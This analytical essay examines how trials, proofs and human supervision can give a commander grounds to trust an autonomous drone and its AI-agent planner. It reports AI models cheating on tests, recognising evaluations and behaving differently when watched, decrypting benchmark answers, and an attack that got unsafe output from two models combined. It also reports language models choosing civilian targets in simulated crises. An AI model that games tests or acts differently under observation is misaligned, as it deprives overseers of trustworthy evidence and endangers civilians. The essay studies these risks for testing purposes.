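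Checking the assumptions therefore answers the objection only for assumptions that the drone can measure in time. Suppose that armourers have fitted a heavier missile, and the drone now needs 90 metres to turn instead of the assumed 60. The proof of claim A no longer applies, even though the software hasn't changed. A monitor that first measures the turning distance inside the square will detect the problem only as the drone leaves it. A hard practice turn on the way to the square would let the monitor detect the problem while the drone could still return home.

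## Systems that learn, plan or recognise tests

A commander can learn something about her next mission from trials and proofs only if the drone she launches is still like the one engineers examined. If the software stays the same between missions, engineers can check this by comparing version numbers. That check is much weaker for an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal over many steps and is usually built around a large language model. An agent can choose its own tools and sources of information, keep notes from one task to the next, and delegate work to other agents.

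Armed forces are starting to buy AI agents for their headquarters. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, which will use agents to scan intelligence continuously and present commanders with options. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines whether current test methods can support such promises.

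Suppose the ministry gives the invented drone an agent as its mission planner. The planner reads the commander's order in plain English, decides where to search, consults any map or radar feed it can reach, directs three small scout drones, and keeps notes for the next mission. The recognition software and the runtime monitor do not change.

### Eight assumptions behind a trial

Richard and colleagues extracted 240 practices, such as test methods, metrics and required procedures, from 26 documents on testing military AI, mostly from the US, the UK and NATO. They then identified the assumptions about the system under test that each one relies on. They kept only assumptions that a document stated or directly implied, which left eight in four groups. The examples in the table apply these assumptions to the invented planner.

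| Group | What testers assume | How the planner could break the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can describe the relevant behaviour in advance | It combines permitted actions in a way nobody listed |
| Specifiability | They can specify the inputs | It consults a traffic camera that played no part in the trial |
| Specifiability | The set of connected tools and systems is fixed | A fourth scout joins after the trial |
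| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | Notes from one trial mission affect the next |
| Stability | Evidence stays current until someone declares a change | Forty missions' worth of notes alter its behaviour under the same version number |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | It begins to favour finding launchers quickly over checking them |
| Composability | Tested parts behave as expected once combined | Two scouts report the same tractor, and the planner counts a convoy |
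| Supervisability | A person can follow what the system is doing and step in | It revises the plan faster than the operator can read it |

Describing a system's behaviour in advance is harder than it may seem. Testers usually sort possible actions into classes and try one or two from each. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that reassigns army units. It might move a maintenance unit between support areas, or remove the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Both are unit reassignments, so a tester who sampled one action from that class could easily miss the disastrous one.

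Their main finding is that agents weaken all eight assumptions, which damages the argument in an assurance case rather than the claim or the evidence. Suppose the planner's drone flies 2,995 trial missions without a mistake, which would support claim C for a drone that never changes. Claim C is still clear and the flight logs are still accurate, but using those logs to predict the next mission relies on the tested and fielded drones being alike. Testers could follow every required procedure and still leave the commander with no good reason to expect the same error rate in service.

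Richard and colleagues inferred the weaknesses from public documents and from the way agents work. They ran no trials, so they can't say how large the effects are. Secret programmes may already deal with some of the weaknesses. A planner whose notes contain only fuel consumption might behave the same way after a hundred missions, so testers should measure how much its behaviour changes instead of presuming the worst.

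### What the next watch inherits

In one of the study's scenarios, an agent maintains a shared picture of the ships, aircraft and submarines around a naval task group. It combines radar, airborne surveillance, acoustic sensors and allied reports, and it chooses which of them to query when it finds a gap. When officers change watch, the new officer inherits the picture.

The picture mixes observations with the agent's inferences from earlier observations, without marking which is which. For example, radar might show a fishing boat turning towards the task group at 02:00, and the agent might infer that the boat is following the group. By 08:00 "hostile vessel following" could be part of the picture, and the new officer could not know that nobody had observed it. The software version has not changed since the trials, so nothing prompts a new test. Freezing the agent's memory would solve this,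 but the navy wanted the agent because it carries the picture from one watch to the next.

The agent's choice of sensors also makes its test results hard to interpret. If testers change the weather to see how well the agent copes, it may switch sensors. The testers then can't easily tell whether the weather or the switch made the picture worse.

Testers would face a similar problem with the invented planner. If they erase its notes before every mission, they get 2,995 comparable missions, but the commander may be using a planner with ten weeks of notes. If they let the notes build up, the missions form one long history, and mission 2,000 is not a repeat of mission 1. A reasonable compromise is to save the notes after 50 missions and start many trials from copies of them. This gives an error rate for that set of notes, but a planner that has spent 50 missions over different terrain will have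 different notes. The testers therefore need several sets, including some that an enemy has tried to corrupt.

Researchers can already separate the effect of an agent's memory on its behaviour from other causes. Richard and colleagues describe work by Dabas and others, who varied what an agent had stored while keeping its tools and surroundings the same, and compared it with an agent that had no memory. To trace a fielded system's behaviour to its memory, engineers need a record of where each stored note came from, and Richard and colleagues find that such records are rare.

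### Three sound plans that clash

In another scenario, an agent turns a campaign objective into options for a commander. It delegates the planning of supply, strikes and intelligence collection to three subagents and merges their answers. Each answer may be sound on its own, but they may assume different timetables or different positions for the same forces. For example, the supply plan might deliver fuel to vehicles at a river crossing on Thursday, while the strike plan needs those vehicles on the far bank on Wednesday.

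Testing the subagents separately can't reveal this mistake, because it exists only in the merged plan. In an ordinary headquarters, the supply officer would probably have noticed it while talking to the officer planning the strikes. The agent now handles the coordination, so those conversations no longer happen.

Testers can run the whole assembly, but the same request can produce a different plan each time. They have to measure this variation before they can attribute an improvement to a new design. Richard and colleagues cite research in which the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the variation between runs.

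Components that seem safe alone can form an unsafe system. In a 2024 experiment that the study cites, an attacker got unsafe output from two models used together 43% of the time, although each complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The 43% doesn't carry over to military planning, because the experiment involved a deliberate attacker rather than a headquarters, but the result does show that testers can't assume the planner and its scouts are safe together because each passed its tests separately.

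### Fifty steps in a row

A mission might take the planner 50 dependent steps, such as choosing a map, sending out a scout and interpreting its report. Suppose each step succeeds 99% of the time, failures are independent and nothing corrects them. The chance that all 50 succeed is:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605, or about 60%

If a mission has 50 steps, each step can fail only about once in 5,000 attempts for all of them to succeed in 99% of missions. A system with an excellent success rate in tests of a single step can therefore still fail often in long missions.

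If a check catches and repairs nine errors in ten, the chance of a mission with no uncorrected errors rises from about 60% to about 95%. Many errors would also be harmless, such as a slightly longer route, so not all of the 40% of missions with errors in the original calculation would end in wrongful attacks.

The average success rate is misleading when failures occur together. Suppose the planner never fails in 90% of missions, but an enemy jams the other 10%, and each step in a jammed mission fails 10% of the time. The average step succeeds 99% of the time, and about 90% of all missions finish without a failure, but only about 1 in 200 jammed missions does.

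Each step also supplies the input for the next. If the planner puts a village in the wrong place at step 4, it will use that wrong location to choose routes and interpret scouts' reports for the rest of the mission. A tester who looks only at the final result may miss such mistakes. The drone could strike the right launcher after the planner had ignored a scout's report of people beside it, and a tester who scored only the choice of target would record a success.

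Richard and colleagues therefore want testers to examine the whole sequence of steps. People can't read thousands of long logs, so some testers use another language model as a judge. This creates a new weakness. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. An enemy who could influence that reasoning could mislead the testers as well as the drone.

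### Three ways to depart from an order

An agent can misread the order, pursue the right goal by means the commander would reject, or change over time. Testers should record these failures separately because they have different remedies.

**Misreading the order.** The commander asks for attacks on air-defence vehicles, and the planner includes any lorry carrying soldiers because they might have shoulder-fired missiles. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported testing a general-purpose model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Although the model completed some tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated could do, it still occasionally misinterpreted nuanced instructions. METR did not report how often this happened.

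Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes a way to measure this in military agents. Operators write typical instructions and record what they mean by each one. A second team adds misleading context, such as planted intelligence. Testers then compare the agent's interpretations with the recorded meanings and calculate an Interpretive Alignment Score:

score = 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N) ÷ N

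N is the number of instructions, and each d is the distance between the intended meaning and the agent's interpretation, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for a complete mismatch. The organisation that buys the system sets the minimum score.

Writing down the intended meanings is useful in itself, because operators may discover that they disagree with one another. But the score is an average, so it can hide a fatal mistake. If an agent interprets 99 instructions perfectly and completely misreads "hold fire", it scores 0.99, far above the 0.7 at which Sahoo would alert the commander. It is also unclear how to measure distance between meanings. Someone has to decide, for example, whether adding radar lorries to the target list is a bigger mistake than adding troop lorries. It would be safer to test the gravest instructions separately and allow no misreadings among them. By the rule for clean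 missions, 299 correct readings of varied orders to hold fire would support a claim that the agent misreads fewer than 1 in 100. The scores in Sahoo's worked example are invented, so the method still needs a real trial.

Richard and colleagues describe an agent that reorders priorities across several levels of command. It might do this in response to new intelligence or because it has misinterpreted the commander's intent, and the resulting orders could be identical. Testers therefore need to know why the agent changed the priorities as well as what it changed.

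Suppose engineers trained the planner to maximise confirmed strikes, with the recognition software doing the confirming. Even if that goal looked right on paper, the planner could score well by unacceptable means, such as approaching tractors from angles at which they resemble launchers.

General-purpose models do take shortcuts of this kind. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that on a task designed to tempt the model into cheating, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, compared with 57% for the previous version, Fable 5.1. These figures come from a single task and a few days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. On most of the other tasks in the same benchmark, Fable 5.2 almost never cheated.

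In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, three older language models made decisions for countries in 90 simulated crises. The average score for the civilian casualties they would accept rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A trial that stopped after the early turns would have made the models look more careful than they were later. But this change happened within a crisis rather than over months of service, and some of it may have been a response to a worsening situation, in which a human commander might also accept more harm. To find out whether a model itself had changed, testers would have to give it the same decision early and late.

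### When a system can tell that it is in a test

A language model can behave differently when something in its input suggests a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model recognised a test of web research and decrypted the answers, an unwanted way of passing it.

Test recognition matters because the commander needs to know how the drone behaves on missions that aren't tests. In another part of the same experiment, peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. A tester who announced the test to Fable 5.2 would have measured about a fifth of the unannounced rate, and running more announced tests would not have corrected the error.

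Test recognition is harder to measure through trials than ordinary distribution shift. Smoke affects a drone's accuracy whether or not anyone is testing it, so testers can fly the drone in smoke and measure the effect. But if the planner responds to signs of a test, every trial that contains those signs is unrepresentative in the same way.

Anthropic assessed a closely related model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that its output expressed suspicion of being tested more often than that of other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with uses such as coding and science. Mythos 5.2 is a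 general-purpose model, so the finding is relevant to a drone only if the drone's planner relies on a model with similar abilities.

A model can also react to a test without mentioning it. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes results from an audit in which an investigator used tools that read a model's internal activity. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. For three other recent Claude models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. But cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

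Recognising a test isn't dangerous if the model behaves the same way regardless. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misaligned behaviour remains low. But recognition doesn't always improve behaviour. Gravity7's essay *The Evaluative Other* recounts that Google DeepMind researchers found Gemini took more unethical actions when it interpreted a scenario as a puzzle. A weapon's planner that mistook a real mission for an exercise might likewise accept a shot it would otherwise have rejected.

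A drone's planner would have plenty of clues that it was being tested. The test range has known coordinates, the same few vehicles may appear every week, and a dummy missile may weigh less than a live one. The planner's memory, if it has one, may also include earlier trials. Testers can remove some of these clues by replaying recordings of real missions. They can also run the same mission with and without a clue and compare the results. They would need about 30 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 34% against 7%. For the same chance of detecting a difference between 1 wrongful attack in 200 missions and 1 in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 of each. So testers can probably detect a system that often behaves differently when it recognises a test, but they could easily miss one that does so rarely, even if the result is deadly.

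### Keeping the evidence current

Engineers can freeze the drone's model, tools and notes so that they don't change. This restores much of the value of the trials, but the drone stops learning while the enemy continues to. Richard and colleagues mention a compromise in which engineers freeze the parts that control actions and let other parts adapt. The planner could then keep learning about wind and fuel but not about targets. But what it learns about wind affects its routes, and the routes determine which vehicles the recognition software processes. Freezing also doesn't prevent test recognition, because a frozen model can still respond to clues that it is being tested.

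A narrower mission reduces what the trials must cover. Richard and colleagues think the public record can't support a broad claim that an agent is safe for command and control, but could support narrower claims once the methods mature. For the planner, such a claim might be that it chooses acceptable search routes over farmland in daylight, using four named data sources and no notes from earlier missions. A separate program can enforce some of these limits by blocking any request to a fifth source, much as the runtime monitor enforces the boundary. Makers of self-driving cars also rely on a narrow operational design domain, but a battlefield is harder to describe in advance because an enemy is trying to change it.

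Testers can repeat a fixed set of missions whenever somebody changes the model, a tool or a scout. Richard and colleagues point to change-control plans for medical devices, which authorise a limited range of changes in advance. If the planner had a similar arrangement, testers would not have to retest everything after a minor update. It would not cover the planner's notes, because nobody declares a change when the planner writes a note. Browne and Bailey (2025) warn in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that a military AI system that was ready at deployment can become "un-ready" later.

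To detect undeclared changes, engineers could keep a frozen copy of the planner that officials approved, replay some real missions to it, and compare its choices with those of the planner in service. A difference shows that the planner has changed, but the change may be an improvement, such as avoiding a lane because farmers use it at dawn.

Monitoring in service is essential, but counting wrongful attacks is a slow way to detect a problem, and each attack may kill someone. If the drone's rate of wrongful attacks rises tenfold, from 1 in 1,000 missions to 1 in 100, there is still a 37% chance that it will fly the next 100 missions without one, and the first warning may be a farmer's death. Engineers should also watch for earlier signs, such as unusual routes, new patterns of tool use or more match scores close to the firing threshold. They should compare these with a fixed baseline as well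 as a recent one, because a baseline that keeps updating can hide a slow decline.

An expiry date means someone has to review the evidence again even if no alarm has sounded. Richard and colleagues recommend defining expiry conditions for remaining uncertainty and assigning it an owner. The conditions for the invented planner might look like this, with illustrative numbers.

| The evidence expires when | Reason |
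|---|---|
| 90 days have passed | The enemy and the farmland may have changed |
| The planner holds notes from more than 50 missions | The trials went no further |
| Anyone changes the model, a tool or a scout | Nobody has tested the new combination |
| The planner and its frozen copy disagree on 5% of replayed choices | Its behaviour has moved away from what officials approved |
| The enemy captures a working drone | The enemy can now study its weaknesses |

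Choosing the thresholds is the hardest part. Richard and colleagues call this a primary unresolved issue, since nobody has established how much change should lead to retesting or withdrawal. Any expiry date will also be inconvenient in a war. If the 90 days run out during an offensive, the unit will want to extend them, and signing an extension is much quicker than retesting the system. The safest rule is for permission to lapse automatically unless the risk owner, who should be outside the unit, renews it for a short period in writing, with reasons.

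### Should agents have a part in lethal decisions?

The case for fielding an agent under narrow claims is partly that human staff also misread orders, take shortcuts and behave better when an inspector visits. Testers can copy a planner, run it ten thousand times and compare what it does when given different notes, which they can't do with a human officer. A planner that used its scouts well might also find people near a launcher whom a hurried staff officer would have missed. And the commander doesn't have to trust the planner with everything, because the runtime monitor can enforce claims A and B however badly the planner plans.

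The case for keeping agents out of lethal decisions rests mainly on claim C. Confidence in that claim depends on trials, which are less reliable when a system learns or recognises tests. All three of the older models tested in simulated crises chose civilian targets, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. These were off-the-shelf models rather than military ones, and newer models might do better, but that possibility doesn't justify putting one in charge of a weapon.

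Using many copies of one system creates a further danger that comparisons with lieutenants leave out. A lieutenant who misreads an order usually causes damage within one patrol, but 200 drones with the same planner could all misread it at once. Richard and colleagues recommend buying from different suppliers because systems built on one model can fail together. That reduces the danger, but every additional planner needs its own trials.

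At present, the stronger case is for keeping these systems out of the decision to fire and allowing them a narrow role in planning the search. But even a planner with no access to the firing circuit could raise the risk by choosing a busier route, because the more harmless vehicles the drone passes, the more likely it is to attack one by mistake. The ministry would therefore also have to limit how many vehicles the planner may lead the armed drone past. Anyone who approves a shot should see the original images, with the planner's inferences clearly marked.

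A ban on weapons that learn in use, which some states already observe as policy, would not be enough either. A planner that learns nothing between missions can still misread an order or respond to signs of a test. A better way to decide whether to give it more authority would be to start it on unarmed scouts. Testers would predict its error rates before each 90-day period, then compare those predictions with its actual error rates on real missions. If the predictions kept failing, there would be no good reason to trust similar ones for armed drones.

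## Giving the order and supervising what follows

On the day of the mission, the commander must decide whether what engineers and lawyers have learned about the drone applies at the place and time of the attack. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires her, as one of those who "plan or decide upon an attack", to verify the target, choose means that reduce civilian harm, judge whether the expected harm would be excessive, and cancel or suspend the attack if the facts change.

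These duties are easiest to apply when a commander points at a vehicle and orders someone to destroy it. In the hypothetical mission, she approves only a description of the target, and the drone selects the vehicle in minute 19.

The standard throughout is mostly feasibility, meaning what is practically possible in the circumstances. The commander can't skip a feasible check merely because it is inconvenient. The ICRC (2021) describes the article as a compromise between military and humanitarian concerns.

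The commander shares these precautionary duties with others. A speaker at a Sanremo roundtable said they fall on anyone with the authority and practical ability to take a precaution, which can include soldiers carrying out the attack (IIHL, 2021). An operator who can recall the drone therefore has far more of these duties than one who can only watch.

### Verifying a target that nobody has picked

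*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) divides verification into gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether an object is a lawful target, and confirming that the object under attack is the right one. Before launch, the commander can decide that certain models of rocket launcher are lawful targets, but Article 57 concerns the objects her forces will actually attack. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives doesn't establish whether the object in front of a sensor is a launcher or a lorry. Sari concludes that nobody can complete verification at activation, and that the weapon itself has to do the last part.

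The ICRC (2026) holds that only humans may determine whether an attack is lawful. Because an autonomous weapon needs no human intervention after activation, humans must make that judgement beforehand for every strike that could happen. Sari replies that no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful if humans had to verify the particular target, since there is no particular target at activation. The ICRC does not draw that conclusion. Sari would drop the rule that machines may never make any part of the legal assessment, because Article 57 identifies the people responsible for verification without limiting the tools they use.

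Sari probably has the better reading of the text, but it does little to reduce the commander's responsibility. If the drone does part of her verification, she needs good reason to trust that part, so whether she has done her legal duty depends partly on the evidence for claim C (at most one wrongful attack in 1,000 missions).

How much she has to trust the weapon depends on how it recognises its targets. Sari compares two systems based on real ones. The Israeli Harpy circles an area, listens for radar signals, checks them against a library of hostile air-defence radars and dives onto a match. If the radar stops transmitting, it breaks off the attack. The signal that triggers the strike is also what makes the object a target. The other system, modelled on the SPICE-250 guided bomb, relies on visual features that its software has learned. These features are only a proxy for what matters legally,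 and a harvester can share some of them. The invented drone also recognises targets by learned visual features.

The drone also can't adjust how much certainty it requires before firing. Sari argues that the certainty the law requires varies with the military advantage and the danger of a mistake. Engineers fixed the drone's firing threshold years ago, so it is the same beside a village as in an empty field. If the commander needs more certainty near the village, she has to exclude that area or have a person check targets there.

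### Choosing means that reduce harm

The commander must consider other weapons before she chooses the drone. According to the ICRC, using an autonomous weapon can't justify leaving out a precaution that would have been feasible with a different weapon. So if she could have sent an aircraft whose crew would have checked the target first, the drone's speed is a poor excuse for having no one check. The duty to take precautions may also require her to prefer an autonomous weapon that people can quickly deactivate over one that they can't.

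If the launchers' radars are on, a weapon that homes in on radar signals would be much less likely than the drone to attack a harvester. But it would be useless against launchers that keep their radars off. This limitation is a reason to send the drone, but it doesn't justify sending the drone without supervision.

She can also restrict what the drone may do. The *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft from the UN talks on autonomous weapons, suggests limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, so that the people responsible can anticipate and control the effects.

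A commander can easily overlook how many engagements the order allows. The drone carries two missiles. After the first strike in the square, farmers may run towards the smoke to help, and the smoke may make the recognition software less reliable. The commander should allow one missile and have the drone hold fire until someone has seen the result.

### Judging proportionality in advance

The commander judges proportionality by comparing the civilian harm she expects with the concrete and direct military advantage she anticipates. She doesn't yet know where the strike will happen or who will be nearby, so the ICRC expects her to make sure every possible strike would be proportionate.

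She can do some of this with a map. Suppose there are ten farmhouses in the square, and her staff calculate that a missile could hurt people within 200 metres. Ten circles of that radius cover about 1.3 of the 16 square kilometres. If she excludes them, every permitted target will be too far from the farmhouses for a strike to hurt the people inside. But she can't protect people who arrive later, such as a farmer on a tractor, in the same way, because she doesn't know where they will be.

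The military advantage can change as well. Destroying a launcher matters a great deal if British aircraft are due overhead at 14:40. If headquarters cancels their flight at 14:10, which the drone would have no way to detect, destroying the launcher may still be worthwhile, but it no longer justifies as much risk to the people nearby.

Sari argues that nobody can complete the proportionality judgement until the weapon has chosen a target. That leaves three ways to comply:

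- People can make the judgement after the drone has picked a vehicle. This requires a picture, a working link and enough time.
- The drone can make it. Sari reports near-universal agreement that proportionality is among the hardest rules to apply, and that current AI can't make the contextual judgements it needs.
- The drone can break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians. This demands less of the software but rules out many attacks.

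In the invented mission, it is best for a human to decide while the link works. If the link fails, the only safe option is to break off, because the drone can't establish by itself that nobody is in the barn.

### Cancelling or suspending the attack

Article 57 also requires people to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that publishes guidance on humanitarian law, explains that forces can't rely only on earlier estimates of that harm and must take account of changes on the ground.

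Nothing can "become apparent" to a commander who receives no information. If that were enough to excuse her, she would have the lightest duty when using the weapon she supervised least. The ICRC largely addresses this problem by saying that designers must let users monitor a weapon and deactivate it in time. It says a weapon that doesn't allow this should destroy or neutralise itself and have a backup device to switch it off. The ICRC also says that instructions issued before an attack aren't sufficient precautions on their own.

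So before launch, the commander should arrange for someone to watch the square who has both the means and the authority to stop the drone without asking her, because finding her could take longer than the drone takes to fire.

### How quickly her information ages

Suppose the farmers have left the square and a photograph confirms that it contains no civilian vehicles. Others enter at random, on average once every two hours. The chance that at least one enters within *t* minutes is:

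1 − e^(−t/120)

For a 30-minute mission, this is 22%. For a five-minute mission, it is 4%.

A smaller square also helps. If traffic is equally likely to cross any stretch of the boundary, halving the length of each side halves the number of arrivals.

| Side of the square | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 km | 22% | 12% | 4% |
| 2 km | 12% | 6% | 2% |
| 1 km | 6% | 3% | 1% |

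These are the chances that someone enters the square after the commander has judged it empty, not the chances that the drone kills someone. The software would ignore most tractors. But once a tractor arrives, her judgement that there was nobody to hurt no longer holds, and she is relying entirely on the software to spare the driver.

The elapsed time is counted from when someone last looked at the square. If the photograph is 10 minutes old at launch, the drone takes 15 minutes to get there and the search lasts 30 minutes, 55 minutes will have passed by the end of the search. The chance of an arrival by then is about 37%.

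The commander could instead give permission for five minutes at a time, looking again before each renewal. Over half an hour, she would make six decisions instead of one, each based on recent facts. The chance of a vehicle arriving during that half hour would still be 22%, but the chance of one arriving since her last look would never exceed 4%. If a tractor turned up, she could withhold the next permission.

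The formula assumes that vehicles arrive independently and at a steady rate, which isn't always true on farmland. If everybody drives home at half past five, a vehicle might enter every 12 minutes. The chance of an arrival would then be 92% in half an hour and 34% even in five minutes. At that hour she should wait, or have a person approve the shot.

### The commander's briefing

General Sir Chris Deverell, a former head of Joint Forces Command, told the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that it is possible to codify what a weapon can and can't do in terms a commander will understand (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He didn't think this would be an excessive burden, because commanders already learn the characteristics of their weapons.

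For the invented mission, the result might fit on one page. The figures are illustrative.

| Item | What the commander reads |
|---|---|
| Permitted use | Six listed models of air-defence vehicle, inside the marked square and outside the farmhouse circles, from 14:00 to 14:30. One missile, then hold fire |
| Known error rate | No wrongful attack in 2,995 trial missions over farmland in clear air. This supports a limit of 1 in 1,000 missions, with 95% confidence |
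| Known weakness | Harvesters with raised pipes score close to the firing threshold |
| Conditions that void the evidence | Smoke, snow or dusk; more than 100 other vehicles; flight below the tested height; any change to the software |
| Last look at the square | 13:35, no civilian vehicles. Expect one arrival every two hours |
| Time to recall | 19 seconds from an event on the ground to a disarmed drone. The drone fires 4 seconds after a match. Nobody can recall a missile |
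| If the link is lost | The drone disarms at once, flies home and stays disarmed |
| If it loses its position | The drone disarms at once and lands at a chosen site if it can still find it |
| Who may recall it | The operator, without asking, or the commander |

The wording of the error rate matters because the shorter "99.9% safe" would leave out that all the trials took place in clear air. A commander who knows the trial conditions can check a weather report to see whether the rate applies to her.

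The conditions that void the evidence should be things the commander's staff can observe, such as smoke. "Outside the operational design domain" would be accurate, but a captain with binoculars couldn't tell when it applied. If any of the conditions is present, the staff should stop the mission and go back to the people who approved the drone. If they only wrote "some smoke, noted" and carried on, the condition would no longer limit the mission.

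The line about recall should worry the commander, because the drone fires 15 seconds before anyone could stop it. The operator can prevent a second strike but not the first. A briefing that included only "operator can recall at any time" would be true but very misleading.

*Case Study*, a training tool made with the UK's defence laboratory, describes hypothetical software that recommends a strike based on flawed data about civilian movements. It suggests remedies such as showing the commander where the data is uncertain, offering alternatives and encouraging her to pause. A paper briefing can do this too. Before she signs, an adviser could ask her to say in her own words when she would *not* use the drone. If she can't answer, she doesn't yet have a well-founded expectation, even though she has read the briefing.

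### Training people to predict the drone

In paragraphs 129 to 131 of JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence wants users to learn from training how a system behaves, what its limits are, and how far to trust it in different uses and conditions. This applies to commanders as well as operators. The training must cover varied scenarios, including edge cases that stress both the human and the machine and make them fall back on other ways of working.

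Ordinary practice flights won't teach a commander how a drone fails. If it makes a mistake on one mission in 1,000, she has about a 10% chance of seeing one in 100 flights. She will probably finish her training with more trust in the drone and no better understanding of its failures. Instructors therefore need to show her recorded or simulated failures far more often than they occur in use, and tell her that the training rate is higher.

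There is evidence that practice with feedback can teach people to predict software. In *Do Explanations Make VQA Models More Predictable to a Human?* (2018), Chandrasekaran and colleagues asked people to predict the answers and failures of a program that answers questions about pictures. People predicted the program better after becoming familiar with its behaviour, without being shown how it worked. The explanations tested, which were meant to reveal how the program reached its answers, didn't improve their predictions. The task was very different from targeting, but the result suggests that an hour spent predicting a system's behaviour and checking those predictions could help the commander more than a diagram of its network.

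To test whether the commander and the operator can predict what the drone will do, a unit could show them 200 recorded scenes, including harvesters, burnt-out launchers and smoke, and ask whether the drone would fire in each one and how sure they are. About nine in ten of the answers they give with 90% confidence should be right. If only six in ten are, the commander and operator are overconfident and need more practice before anyone relies on their judgement.

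Paragraph 131 also suggests collaborative training, in which people and AI learn from each other. When this happens, the ministry requires each team's overall behaviour to be assured separately. This is a serious burden for an armed drone, because a drone that has adapted to one operator no longer behaves quite as it did in the trials.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking it against other information. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) studied it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, using a simulated flight task. Students followed a target on a screen and watched gauges. Some had a computer aid that told them when a gauge needed attention and what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

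On six occasions, the aid did not flag an event that needed a response. Students with the aid responded to 59% of these events, and students without one responded to 97%. On six other occasions, the aid recommended a wrong action, and students with the aid followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, even though the gauges in front of them showed the correct information.

The participants were students in a laboratory, not trained operators with lives at stake, so the percentages can't be applied directly to drone operators. But they do illustrate how little protection a human check might add. An operator who approved 65% of the drone's wrongful choices would reduce the error rate from 1 in 1,000 missions to only about 1 in 1,500. An operator who approved 10% would reduce it to 1 in 10,000.

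The students also had gauges that were independent of the aid, which a drone operator may lack. In *Written evidence submitted to UK Parliament Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee*, Breeze (2023) worries that a person in the loop often sees only information that an algorithm has already filtered. An operator whose screen shows a red box labelled "launcher, 96%" sees the software's answer before forming their own. It would be better to show the plain image first, ask what the object is, and only then reveal the label. JSP 936 is a step in this direction for advisory software, since it asks teams to identify alternative sources of information and where they come from.

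### Too little time and too many drones

In the briefing, a careful operator needs 19 seconds to stop a strike: one for the picture to arrive, 15 to study it, one for the command to reach the drone and two for the drone to respond. If the drone fires four seconds after it matches a target, even a perfect operator could not stop any wrongful first strike.

Engineers could make the drone wait 30 seconds after a match, following the vehicle as it waits. The operator would then have 11 seconds to spare. Some launchers would escape into woods or barns, but the delay is usually acceptable over farmland, unlike on a ship under missile attack.

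Supervising several drones quickly uses up the operator's spare time. Suppose each drone finds possible targets at random, one every ten minutes on average, and the operator takes 20 seconds to deal with each target. The table gives the chance that another drone needs attention while the operator is busy with one.

| Drones per operator | Chance of another alert during a check | Share of the operator's time |
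|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 7% |
| 10 | 26% | 33% |
| 30 | 62% | 100% |

With ten drones, about a quarter of checks would already overlap with a new alert, and the 11 spare seconds wouldn't always cover the wait, even though the operator seems to be idle two-thirds of the time. If a manager added drones to use that idle time, the waits would get longer, and with 30 drones the queue would keep growing. Alerts also tend to arrive together, for instance when a convoy drives past several drones.

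The ministry should base the number of drones per operator on the busiest five minutes of a realistic exercise, not on the average. If more alerts arrive than the operator can handle, the remaining drones should hold fire.

### Does a veto preserve responsibility?

Lord Browne, a member of the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, complained that people often call a weapon human-controlled "because you can switch it off". He was right to be suspicious, but a veto can be valuable because it keeps a human decision in the mission after the drone has picked a vehicle, when there is a particular target to verify and particular bystanders to consider. It also gives someone the means to meet the duty to cancel. Holding people responsible can also make them more careful. In a follow-up experiment published in 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that participants relied less blindly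 on the computer when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

The opposing argument is that a veto nobody can use in time protects only the people who designed the mission. After a wrongful strike, they can point out that the operator had a veto button and didn't press it. The operator gets the blame for a decision that the commander made when she accepted the four-second delay, or that the ministry made when it assigned 30 drones to one person. Making the operator answerable can't improve the check, because it takes 19 seconds and only four are available.

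These arguments concern different kinds of veto, and each is right about the kind it describes. A veto preserves responsibility if the operator has a clear picture, enough time, the authority to refuse and no reason to fear refusing. If any of these is missing, responsibility for the strike stays mainly with whoever chose the arrangement. The operator may still be at fault for ignoring an obvious school bus for 20 seconds, but not for failing to react within four seconds.

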